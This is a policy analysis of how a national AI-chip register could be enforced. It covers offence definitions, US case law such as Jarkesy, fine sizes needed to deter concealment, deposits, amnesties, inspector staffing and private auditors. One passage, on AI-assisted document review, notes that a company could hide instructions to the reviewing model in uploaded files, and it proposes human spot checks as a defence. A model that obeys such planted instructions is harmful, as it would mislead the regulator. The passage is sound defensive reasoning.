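
The law has to treat an owner who hid 5,000 chips differently from one who only missed the deadline for declaring them. The 2024 proposal suggests graduated penalties that would distinguish accidental non-disclosure from deliberate evasion and obstruction, and would also depend on a company's resources. A small company might get a warning letter, while a large multinational that wilfully broke the rules could face major fines or criminal charges.

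The degree of fault should decide what kind of penalty a company faces, and the company's size should affect only the amount of a fine. Smugglers often work through tiny firms set up for the purpose, so they would benefit from a scale that was lenient to small companies whatever they had done. A multinational that mistypes a postcode should get only a letter from the regulator, despite its size.

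### The offences

| Offence | What the authorities must prove | Who is liable | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to register | The chip was in scope, this person had the duty to register it, and the deadline passed without an entry | The owner, or the operator if the law gives it the duty | Warning, then civil fine; criminal charge if the person knew of the duty and ignored it |
| Filing late | The entry or update arrived after the deadline | Whoever had to file, including a seller reporting a sale | Warning, then a fixed fine per day |
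| Filing falsely through carelessness | The entry was untrue when made, and a reasonably careful company would have noticed | The company that filed | Warning if it corrects the entry promptly; civil fine if it keeps happening |
| Filing falsely with knowledge | The entry was untrue on a point that matters, and the person knew | The company, the person who filed, and any director or seller who knowingly took part | Criminal charge, or a large civil fine if the proof is weaker |
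| Obstructing an inspector | The inspector had legal authority, and the person knowingly blocked or misled them | Anyone, including landlords and auditors | Civil fine for delay; criminal charge for deception or destroying evidence |
| Tampering with an identifier | The person knowingly removed, changed or copied it without permission | Whoever did it or ordered it, and anyone who knowingly sells the chip | Criminal charge |

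Neither late filing nor failing to register requires proof of intent, so the regulator needs a simple way to separate them. It could treat an entry as late if the owner files it before anyone asks about the chips, and as a failure to register otherwise. Owners who have missed a deadline would then have a reason to file anyway. The Commerce Department can already fine exporters up to $1,740 for each day that a required export filing is late, with a ceiling for each violation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations*.

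An outdated entry was true when filed, so the offence is failing to report the change on time, not making a false filing. US export law is stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section of the Export Control Reform Act, a company's statement to the Commerce Department in connection with a licence stays in effect, and the company must report a material change as soon as it learns something that would alert a reasonably prudent person to it. A chip register could use the same rule for large holdings, where a seven-day delay might be too long.

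The operator of a building often doesn't know what its tenants have in their racks. It should be liable for its own declaration, which covers details such as the tenants' names and how much power each one uses, but not for its tenants' declarations.

A tampering offence needs an exception for repairs, because a technician who replaces a faulty board may have to change its serial number. US law on vehicle identification numbers has such an exception. The conduct worth punishing looks more like the relabelling alleged in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, in which warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with those of a fake company called "Sandkyan". The paperwork allegedly described the GPUs as generic computer parts.

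Insisting on a warrant shouldn't count as obstruction when the law requires one. Staging replica servers, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did, clearly should.

### A typing error, a director and a reseller

Suppose a clerk uploads a spreadsheet that lists 5,000 chips in a company's Ohio data centre when they are in its Texas one. This one mistake creates 5,000 false entries in the register. If the law sets a maximum fine for each violation, it has to say whether that counts as one violation or 5,000. The maximum civil fine under US export law is $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. Applied to each chip, the $374,474 fine would total nearly $1.9 billion, more than nine times what the chips cost at $40,000 each.

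When nobody lied, the law should set penalties per mistake rather than per chip. A correction notice is enough for a clerical error if the company fixes it within, say, five business days, which is the limit in the US system for tracking radioactive sources. A notice is not enough if the company notices the error in April and leaves it until an inspection in October, but prosecutors would struggle to call the original filing a knowing lie because it was only careless. The law therefore needs a separate duty to correct known errors, with penalties that approach those for lying.

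The case against a director depends on what the director knew. Suppose the chief executive of a cloud company hears that a customer's new data centre has no electricity supply, tells her staff not to send her the site audit, and then signs the annual declaration. US courts can treat this as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Her instruction to the staff is good evidence of both. A criminal charge would probably fail against a director who was only careless and never read the audits.

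A regulator can make it easier to prosecute directors for false declarations by requiring them to declare that they made specific checks, such as reading the latest audit and comparing the chip count with the electricity bills. A director who signs without making those checks must have known that her declaration was false, so prosecutors don't need to show what she believed about the chips.

Some laws punish senior managers without proof that they knew of the offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. Imprisoning managers on this basis seems too harsh for misreporting to a chip register, but a modest personal fine might be justified when a company repeatedly ignores correction notices.

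Suppose a university buys 40 H100s from a reseller who has stuck other chips' serial numbers on them, and registers the false numbers in good faith. The university has committed an offence only if a careful buyer would have noticed, which depends on what checks were practical. Once the chips are installed, the university can request an attestation from each one and compare it with the label, so it should do that before it confirms the entry. This check is not available to a distributor that never opens the boxes.

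The reseller never filed anything with the register, but it caused the false entries. The Export Control Reform Act covers false statements that a person makes to officials "indirectly through any other person". A chip-register law would need similar wording, or the reseller could say that only the university had made a statement.

### What the law already punishes

In most chip-smuggling cases so far, the buyer has allegedly deceived the seller. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, of giving manufacturers documents that named users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers with H100s, worth about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed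 a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

Charges against three men over an order of 750 servers for about $170 million also involve a false certificate. Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026) reports that one of them, Tommy Shad English, allegedly placed the order for a company in Thailand and signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers were not going to China. In emails about an upcoming compliance review, the seller called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. A seller that noticed this and shipped the servers anyway would be in much the same position as the director who avoids the audit.

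The Export Control Reform Act forbids lying in export documents or during investigations, and ignoring reporting or record-keeping rules. An individual who wilfully breaks the Act faces up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal fine can reach $1 million. The government can impose civil fines without proving wilfulness, and it can ban a company from exporting controlled goods. The maximum civil fine normally rises with inflation, but it stayed at the 2025 level in 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains.

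Two general federal crimes would apply to a chip register from its first day. Knowingly making a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction carries up to five years in prison. Conspiracy carries the same maximum. It requires an agreement to commit a federal crime or defraud the government, and at least one step towards doing so. Two managers who agreed to hide a cluster could be guilty of conspiracy even if an auditor stopped the false filing.

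These crimes leave a gap when an owner files nothing, because the owner has made no statement. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the owner had a duty to report the chips and actively concealed them. The false-statement law might also not cover filings made directly to the international non-profit that would keep the register under the 2024 proposal. Companies should therefore file with their national regulator, which can pass the data to the non-profit.

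### Cases with an outcome

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, though the court records stayed sealed until December. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. The Wire China reports that Hsu bought thousands of the chips from the computer maker Lenovo, so the seller's size and experience didn't prevent the scheme.

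Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for an export violation, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Knowingly filing false export information also carries a five-year maximum, and is probably the closest existing US offence to lying on a chip register. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a possible reduction in his sentence. Hao Global faced probation and a fine of up to twice the gross gain.

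Maximum sentences are a poor guide to what defendants receive. In June, a California federal court sentenced a man to a year and a day for conspiring to illegally export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Large companies usually settle. Cadence, the design-software maker, resolved its civil and criminal cases together in July 2025, with the $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. The case concerned software sold to a restricted Chinese buyer, not a false register, but a chip regulator could also combine civil and criminal penalties. BIS has to prove less for its civil penalty, and prosecutors can concentrate on deliberate conduct.

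Singapore has used fraud law rather than export law to pursue false declarations. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with servers worth about $390 million. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and went on to Malaysia. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its fraud law carries up to 20 years in prison. In mid-2025 the court was still adjourning the case while investigators waited for information from abroad.

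A fraud charge works only if the buyer deceived the supplier. If the supplier's own staff took part in the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, it is less clear whom the buyer defrauded. An offence of lying to the register avoids that problem because it does not depend on what the supplier knew.

### Fines without a jury

US agencies have long imposed many fines themselves, after a hearing before one of their own officials. The Export Control Reform Act provides for such hearings, but *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) made it uncertain which fines agencies can still impose this way.

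The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", roughly the kinds of case that English courts once tried with juries. In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't fine someone for securities fraud without a jury trial, because the fine was meant to punish and the offence closely resembled common-law fraud. The Court kept an exception for "public rights", which covers areas such as tax collection, immigration and foreign commerce. It also left in place *Atlas Roofing*, the earlier decision allowing an agency to impose workplace-safety fines without a jury, because those detailed technical rules had no common-law equivalent.

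On this reasoning, a chip regulator could probably fine companies for late or missing entries without going to court, because deadlines and serial-number formats look much more like a building code than like fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) reports that appeals courts have since allowed agencies to impose their own fines for breaking rules on nursing homes and on transporting hazardous goods by air. A knowingly false entry resembles fraud, so a company accused of making one would have a strong claim to a jury trial.

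The courts don't all agree on the test. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to let an agency fine a shop in its own proceedings for selling unauthorised vapes. It compared the offence to old claims against people who sold bad food or wine. A company with a data centre in Texas might therefore challenge even a fine for missing entries. In another case, the same court extended *Jarkesy* from fines to an agency's order to stop deceptive advertising.

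The exception for foreign commerce may protect BIS when it fines exporters. A regulator would have more difficulty relying on that exception for a register of chips that stay in the country. In 2024, Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* called it unclear whether the public-rights exception extended to national security, particularly for fraudulent or wilful conduct. *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, a case about fines and back pay involving farm workers on temporary visas, may provide more guidance. The Supreme Court heard it on 10 November 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC*, and had not decided it by early December.

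Congress can avoid most of this uncertainty by copying how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposes fines. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the FCC's fines against phone companies, including one of about $57 million against AT&T. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's orders to pay are not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has to sue and prove the case from scratch, before a jury if the company wants one. Until the department wins, no interest accrues, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the company.

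A chip regulator with this system could investigate, state its findings and propose a fine. Most companies would probably pay a small fine to avoid the expense of a trial. But the regulator would have to be careful about how it pressed them to pay, because refusing to process a company's new entries until it paid would make the proposed fine start to look binding. The regulator would also depend on the Justice Department's willingness to sue, unless Congress let it go to court itself.

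### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by concealing chips and expects the regulator to catch it one time in five. If the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, the expected fine has to exceed the gain:

chance of detection × fine > gain

0.2 × fine > $10 million

fine > $50 million

This assumes the company keeps the $10 million even when the regulator catches it. If the regulator also confiscates the gain, the company keeps it only four times in five, for an average of $8 million, and any fine above $40 million makes misreporting unprofitable on average.

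Fines under US export law are often too low to deter violations. With a one-in-five chance of detection, a fine of twice the transaction's value costs a smuggler 40% of that value on average, so smuggling still pays if the profit is higher. A company that conceals chips domestically may not have made a transaction, and the maximum fine would then be $374,474 per violation, or about $75,000 on average, against a gain of $10 million. A chip-register law should instead tie the maximum fine for deliberate misreporting to the value of the hidden chips. Offsetting the $10 million gain would require a $50 million fine, which is a quarter of the chips' value if the company hid 5,000 chips worth $200 million.

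BIS also considers its fines too low. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegal exports to a restricted company. According to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026), the agency's head of export enforcement, David Peters, called this the statutory maximum. A maximum fine of that size implies exports worth about $126 million. Peters told a House subcommittee that the Act's financial penalties were not enough to deter offenders, and noted that the law on military exports allows up to $1.2 million per violation.

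Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence. A $50 million fine deters a shell company with $100,000 in the bank no more than a $100,000 fine does. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* reports that Hao Global was a shell company with virtually no assets, according to the US attorney in Houston, and that more than $50 million that tied back to China financed the scheme. In such cases, the authorities have to seize the chips and prosecute the people behind the company.

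Even if a company can pay its fine for misreporting, the person who decided to lie usually doesn't pay any of it. A sales manager may get a bonus for the sale and be working somewhere else by the time the shareholders bear the loss. Prison and personal fines punish the manager directly, which is one reason to keep criminal charges for deliberate misreporting even if civil fines are high.

If the company pays the fine five years later and could earn 10% a year on the money, the fine has to be about $80 million to have the same effect as $50 million today. Nobody knows the true detection rate for chips, and the company acts on its own guess. If it thinks the chance of detection is one in 20, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

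A fine may not deter a government-backed buyer, whose government can reimburse it, or a developer that expects a secret training run to decide a race with its rivals. In these cases, the regulator needs to prevent the offence by stopping deliveries or seizing chips. Ordinary companies might also fear losing access to new chips more than any fine, in which case the fine needed to deter them is smaller than a calculation based on fines alone suggests.

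Raising the chance of detection helps in nearly all these cases. If better inspections doubled it from one in five to two in five, a fine just above $25 million would be enough to deter misreporting for the same gain. Smaller fines are easier for companies to pay and for courts to accept, and they do less damage when the regulator gets a case wrong.

### The deposit scheme

The 2024 proposal would also require a chipmaker to pay a refundable deposit of, say, 5% of a chip's cost when it produced the chip. On a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000. Each year for five years, whoever owned the chip at the time would get $400 back. If random checks found a batch of chips with inaccurate entries, the owner would forfeit part of the deposit.

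Refundable deposits work best against missing entries. An owner who never registers 5,000 new chips can't claim the refunds and loses $10 million, even if nobody finds the chips. That loss cancels the entire gain for the company in the deterrence calculation. A fine would have to reach $50 million to do the same, and prosecutors would first have to discover the chips and prove who was responsible. The regulator could also use unclaimed deposits to identify which chips to look for and who last had them.

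The deposit is a much weaker defence against false entries. A front company in Malaysia could register the chips, send them to China and keep claiming the refunds. It would lose the deposit only if caught, so with a one-in-five chance of detection, its expected loss on a $10 million deposit would be $2 million. The regulator could require a signed, timed reply from the chip before each refund. That would also give honest owners a reason to switch on the location check.

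The incentive shrinks every year. After three payments, only $800 per chip is left, although a three-year-old chip may still be very useful for training. A smuggler would also be willing to forfeit the full $2,000 if a foreign buyer paid more than 5% above the normal price. A higher deposit would help with both problems but tie up more money. Even at 5%, a company that bought a million chips would have $2 billion tied up at first. If it could earn 5% a year on that money, the five-year delay would cost it about $300 per chip.

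In many countries, deposits are easier to introduce than a new criminal law because only a few manufacturers have to collect them. But the millions of chips already sold carry no deposit, and a government can't count on foreign chipmakers outside the scheme to collect one.

*Jarkesy* could also cause trouble for deposits. The FCC's fines survived because companies could demand a jury trial before they had to pay. With a deposit, the regulator already has the money, so keeping it because of a false entry might count as a binding penalty. It would probably be safer to treat the refund as a payment that owners earn by proving where their chips are, and to leave accusations of lying to the courts. An owner who did not provide that proof would then lose that year's $400 without being accused of an offence.

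This suggests using deposits to encourage routine accuracy and prosecution for deliberate deception. A deposit can give a busy company a reason to update its entries, and the regulator can keep it even if the company is a shell with no other assets. But no deposit of a practical size would deter someone like Hsu, who handled $160 million worth of chips with other people's money.

### Voluntary disclosure and amnesties

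Companies often find their own errors before the regulator does, so penalties should encourage them to report those errors. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government consider a company's cooperation in disclosing a violation when it sets a civil fine. The US Treasury's sanctions office has a more precise rule for egregious cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased*. It starts its calculation of the fine at the statutory maximum, or at half the maximum if the company disclosed the violation itself.

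Halving the fine for companies that confess may not persuade one that deliberately concealed chips to come forward. If the full fine is $50 million and the chance of detection is one in five, staying silent costs $10 million on average, while confessing costs $25 million. The company would confess only if it thought the regulator had a more than 50% chance of finding out.

A larger discount would make concealment profitable. To persuade this company to confess, the regulator would have to charge it less than $10 million, so it could gain $10 million by concealing the chips, confess afterwards and keep a profit. The regulator can't solve this by adjusting the discount, but it can make silence riskier, for example by paying informants, so that managers worry about what their colleagues will report. It can also save the best terms for companies that confess before they have gained much.

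The regulator should not fine a company for a careless mistake that the company finds itself and corrects promptly, because an accurate register is worth more than a small fine. This exemption shouldn't apply if the company already knows that an inspection is coming. The regulator should eventually fine a company that keeps disclosing the same error, since the company has evidently decided that disclosing it costs less than fixing its software.

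When the register opens, many owners won't know which of their chips are in scope, so an amnesty of a few months would make sense. When Congress rewrote the rules for the firearms register in 1968, it gave people a 30-day amnesty to register weapons they already had. The regulator should say there will be no second amnesty, because owners who expect one will wait for it.

An amnesty must also specify which offences it forgives. If it covers only the failure to register, people with smuggled or stolen chips will not come forward. If it also covers smuggling and theft, it legalises the chips and rewards the people who smuggled or stole them. A sensible compromise is to forgive late registration for everyone but not the smuggling or theft itself. An innocent buyer who learns that a reseller sold them smuggled chips could then register the chips without fear of prosecution and give investigators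 the reseller's name.

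## Staff, money and outside auditors

Penalties deter misreporting only if companies expect the regulator to find it, and the regulator needs staff to do that. No country has staffed a general chip regulator, so any headcount is a guess. The estimate below assumes a large country with 500 sites above the registration threshold.

| Function | Assumed workload | People |
|---|---|---|
| Register operation | Accounts, identity checks, corrections, software and a help desk | 25 |
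| Data analysis | 10,000 unexplained discrepancies a year, half a day each | 25 |
| Inspection | Two visits a year to each of 500 sites | 120 |
| Investigation | 500 cases a year, each open for a year, 15 per investigator | 33 |
| Chip engineering | Testing suspect hardware, advising inspectors, giving expert evidence | 15 |
| Law | Warrants, proposed fines, work with prosecutors | 15 |

That makes 233 people, or nearly 270 with another 15% for managers and support staff. The figures for engineers and lawyers are the least certain. The help desk estimate can use a figure from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* lists 35,516 phone and email enquiries from exporters in a year. At 20 minutes each, answering them would take seven or eight full-time staff.

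The caseload of 15 is deliberately light. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) put the average load of its enforcement agents at 26 cases and 19 leads, far above comparable agencies. An agency asking for money has a reason to stress how busy it is, but an agent with 45 open matters could spend only about four working days a year on each one.

### How many inspectors

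Inspectors make up half the total, so their number deserves the most scrutiny. Suppose four people make each visit and spend six days on it, including preparation, travel and the report:

500 sites × 2 visits × 4 people × 6 days = 24,000 person-days

An inspector who works 200 days a year, after leave and training, can supply 200 of those, so the regulator needs 120.

A six-day visit is reasonable for a site where 1% of the entries are false. The sample of about 300 chips takes 25 hours to check, so two pairs of inspectors can finish in under two days. If inspectors recognise only one fake in five, they need a larger sample, which takes the two pairs eight days to check instead of two. The whole visit would then take 12 days, and the regulator would need 240 inspectors.

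The threshold matters even more. Nobody has counted how many sites each possible threshold would cover, so the site numbers in the next table are assumptions too.

| Scenario | Person-days a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 very large sites, two full visits | 2,400 | 12 |
| 500 sites, two full visits | 24,000 | 120 |
| 500 sites, one full visit and one remote check of two person-days | 13,000 | 65 |
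| 5,000 sites, two full visits | 240,000 | 1,200 |
| 5,000 sites: two full visits to the largest 500; two people for two days at the rest, every other year | 33,000 | 165 |
| 5,000 sites: one full visit and one remote check at the largest 500; a one-day remote check at the rest, with a short visit to 5% of them | 18,400 | 92 |

A regulator that lowers the threshold and keeps the same routine for everyone needs ten times the staff. If it checks small sites remotely and visits few of them, it can cover ten times as many sites with fewer inspectors than the basic estimate. The estimate in the last row is low partly because it assumes the regulator accepts a blind spot: a chip that is switched off can't send a timed reply, and an inspector would visit a given small site only once in 20 years on average.

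BIS's own visits are much shorter. It completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2025, and officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them, according to Mondaq. BIS had about 25 such officers, so each did roughly 65 checks, or one every three working days. The estimate above is 24 person-days per visit, eight times as much. But a BIS officer often has to confirm only a single shipment, while a chip inspector would test a whole building's inventory.

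### Nuclear sites and gun shops

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) have very different inspection regimes. In 2022 the IAEA applied safeguards at about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, with somewhat under 300 inspectors. That is four or five sites per inspector, close to the four in the basic chip estimate. The inspectors carried out about 3,000 verifications, on average more than two per site, although they visit some plants constantly and others rarely.

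ATF had roughly 750 inspectors, who also deal with explosives, for more than 130,000 firearms licence holders, or over 170 each. They completed about 7,000 firearms compliance inspections in fiscal 2022. At that rate, an average licence holder could expect an inspection about every 19 years, while ATF has long aimed for one every three to five years. Even with more staff, ATF could not have inspected dealers as often as the IAEA inspects its sites, because federal law generally allows only one compliance inspection of a dealer a year without a warrant.

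A chip regulator with a high threshold would resemble the IAEA, while one that registered every cluster of 17 H100s could end up like ATF. The IAEA figures also suggest that 120 inspectors may be too few. IAEA inspectors spent around 14,000 days in the field in 2022, or about 50 each. Chip inspectors would spend 100 days a year in the field if travel and time on site took up half of each six-day visit. IAEA inspectors travel further and do other work between trips, but if chip inspectors also managed only 50 days, the regulator would need twice as many of them.

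Hiring only inspectors would still be a mistake. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The 25 analysts in the estimate are the people most likely to find an undeclared site.

### What BIS has and what it has asked for

BIS provides the best evidence on what such work costs. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to a new office for the security of technology supply chains. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. The unit that handles export licences went from 217 to 218, although it was processing 53% more applications by 2023.

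Congress gave BIS $191 million for 2024 and $235 million for 2026, and the administration asked for $450 million for 2027. Kessler (2026), the agency's head, told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669 and the number of officers abroad from 25 to 65. The request includes 290 more agents and 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

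Reports differ on whether the 1,077 positions in the request are a total or an addition. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027* (2026) describes them as an addition, which is almost certainly wrong. Kessler's figures imply 370 new enforcement positions and 38 for engineers, and the request has another 40 for tariff investigations, which makes 448 new positions. If 1,077 is the total, 629 of the positions already exist, which is plausible for an agency that had 585 in 2024 and has added enforcement staff since. The previous year's request also gave a total, 830, of which 245 were new.

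Congress hasn't approved any of the increase. Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026) reports that a House committee passed its spending bill in May by 32 votes to 28. A summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats shows that the bill includes the full $450 million for BIS. The Senate committee's version, released in November, gives BIS $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that a stopgap keeps spending at roughly the 2026 level until 11 December, and that the Senate had passed none of its 2027 spending bills by late November. Both committees want a large increase, so BIS will probably get one eventually.

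### When the staff leave

Extra funding has not yet increased BIS's staff. An April 2026 Bloomberg article, republished by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, reported that BIS's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. Nearly a fifth of the staff who write rules and handle licences had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025.

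Licensing delays grew at the same time. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat and a critic of the administration, wrote in a letter that licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS processed 30,500 applications, 20% fewer than in an average year from 2019 to 2023.

Departures explain only part of this. Transport Topics also reports that licensing was paused early in 2025 and that senior officials insisted on reviewing routine applications. A person familiar with BIS's operations denied that the closer control had caused a backlog, and blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. But BIS processed about 25% fewer licences that year, or about 12% fewer per application received. A chip register would be vulnerable to the same delays, since an entry that waits two months for approval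 is likely to be outdated when it appears.

A different problem in enforcement has been that nobody was tracking unfinished checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved in China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. It found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and staff had failed to close the other 76 on time, leaving half of those open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put a buyer with a bad result on the agency's watch list, so the buyer escaped extra screening.

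BIS managers learned of all this from the auditors. The case system couldn't send reminders, and supervisors had to open each record to see whether it was overdue. BIS accepted the recommendations, but it planned to replace its computer systems rather than add alerts to the old one. More inspectors would not have fixed the problem, and might have made it worse by producing more results for the same few people to process.

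A chip regulator therefore needs a case system with deadlines before it hires its hundredth inspector, and it needs to record how long each task takes. GAO criticised BIS for tracking the number of licences and checks but not the hours or staff they required, and found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016. With a year of timesheets, a chip regulator could replace the six-day assumption with a measured figure.

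### Chip engineers and AI reviewers

BIS wants its 38 engineers to make technical assessments and, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, to testify in criminal trials. A chip regulator would recruit from the companies it inspects. The maximum salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale is just under $200,000, and an experienced Nvidia engineer can earn several times that.

The regulator can manage with few specialists if it is realistic about which jobs need one. An inspector has to know how to power up a server, run an attestation and notice a swapped board. A good data-centre technician will already know some of this and can learn the rest in a few months. The regulator also needs perhaps 15 people who understand how someone could fake an attestation. It could pay them special rates, hire them for fixed terms or borrow them from national laboratories, which run large GPU clusters.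 Borrowing engineers from chipmakers would be quicker, but they shouldn't work on entries from their own employer or its big customers.

Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the document review, with companies uploading their licences, invoices and waybills to a BIS platform. Current models are well suited to comparing thousands of documents in several languages. If preparation takes two of the six days of a visit and AI cuts that to one, the basic estimate falls from 120 inspectors to 100.

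It helps less with deciding which discrepancies matter. Suppose a register handles a million transfers a year, 100 of which are diversions, and a model flags 90% of the diversions and 1% of the honest transfers. Analysts would receive about 10,090 flags, only 90 of them for real diversions. At half a day each, checking the flags would keep all 25 analysts busy for the year. Cutting the false alarms to 0.1% would reduce the work to about three analysts, so the model's error rate matters more than how fast it reads.

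An AI model that sees only the company's documents can't detect a forgery that is consistent throughout, so someone still has to get records from outside the company. A dishonest company could also hide instructions to the model in a file it uploads, so staff should read a random sample of the files the model has passed. A person should sign any accusation, because the regulator will have to defend it in court.

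### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close the gap at BIS, and they prefer methods that private companies can carry out. The main proposal, from Onni Aarne and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, is for BIS to accredit independent auditors to do some of the checking. Avellar and Grunewald say these auditors could do most of the checks that BIS does and examine whether exporters really investigate their customers. No such accreditation system exists yet.

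Speed is the best reason to try outside auditors. Large inspection and accounting firms already have offices in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore, can hire without waiting for Congress, and can pay engineers market salaries. A host government that would object to American officials in a data centre may accept a private firm invited by the owner. The regulator could also manage with a much smaller staff. If auditors made 900 of the 1,000 annual visits in the basic estimate, and the regulator made the other 100 and repeated 90 of the auditors' visits, it would need about 23 inspectors instead of 120, plus a few people to run the accreditation.

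If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a financial reason to overlook misreporting. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. Reporting a serious discrepancy could cost the auditor $1 million. Suppose also that the regulator repeats one visit in ten and withdraws accreditation from any auditor that passed a bad site. An auditor with 50 such clients would be risking $50 million of business, for an expected loss of $5 million, so it would do better to report the discrepancy. With only three clients, the expected loss falls to $300,000 on $3 million of business, and the auditor would do better not to report it. The main concern is therefore small firms that depend on one big customer, and an accreditation system open to everybody would attract them.

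Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested several remedies together at about half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old rules to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

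Chip auditing could copy nearly all of this. Companies would pay into a pool, and the regulator would assign the auditors, who would report directly to it. The experiment can't show how well this would work against smugglers, who have more to gain from a false report than a factory owner does and might bribe whoever is sent. Government staff therefore have to make the repeat visits and test whether the chips work.

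Auditors also have no power to enter a building or demand records, so the law would have to make giving them access a condition of registration and let the regulator take over when a company refuses. They would need confidential data too, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform through which auditors could see relevant export filings. A firm that audits one cloud company and advises its competitor should not have access to that platform.

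### Taxes, fees or fines

The BIS request for 2027 comes to about $418,000 per position, including offices, travel and computers. At that rate, the 270 people in the estimate would cost roughly $110 million a year.

Tax funding keeps the regulator independent of the companies it inspects, but ties it to the annual budget. The 43-day government shutdown in 2025 slowed licensing, and a stopgap budget can freeze hiring plans for months. A shutdown could also stop inspections on a date known in advance, so companies could plan to move chips while no one was checking.

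Registration fees would be more predictable and would add little to the price of a chip. If the world's stock grows by 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 72% of that goes to the United States, the country will add about 22 million H100-equivalents that year. Even if each new chip counted as four H100-equivalents, that would be about five million chips. A one-off fee of $22 per chip, less than 0.1% of the price of a $40,000 chip, would cover the regulator's whole budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. BIS could not simply do the same under existing law, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids it to charge for licence applications.

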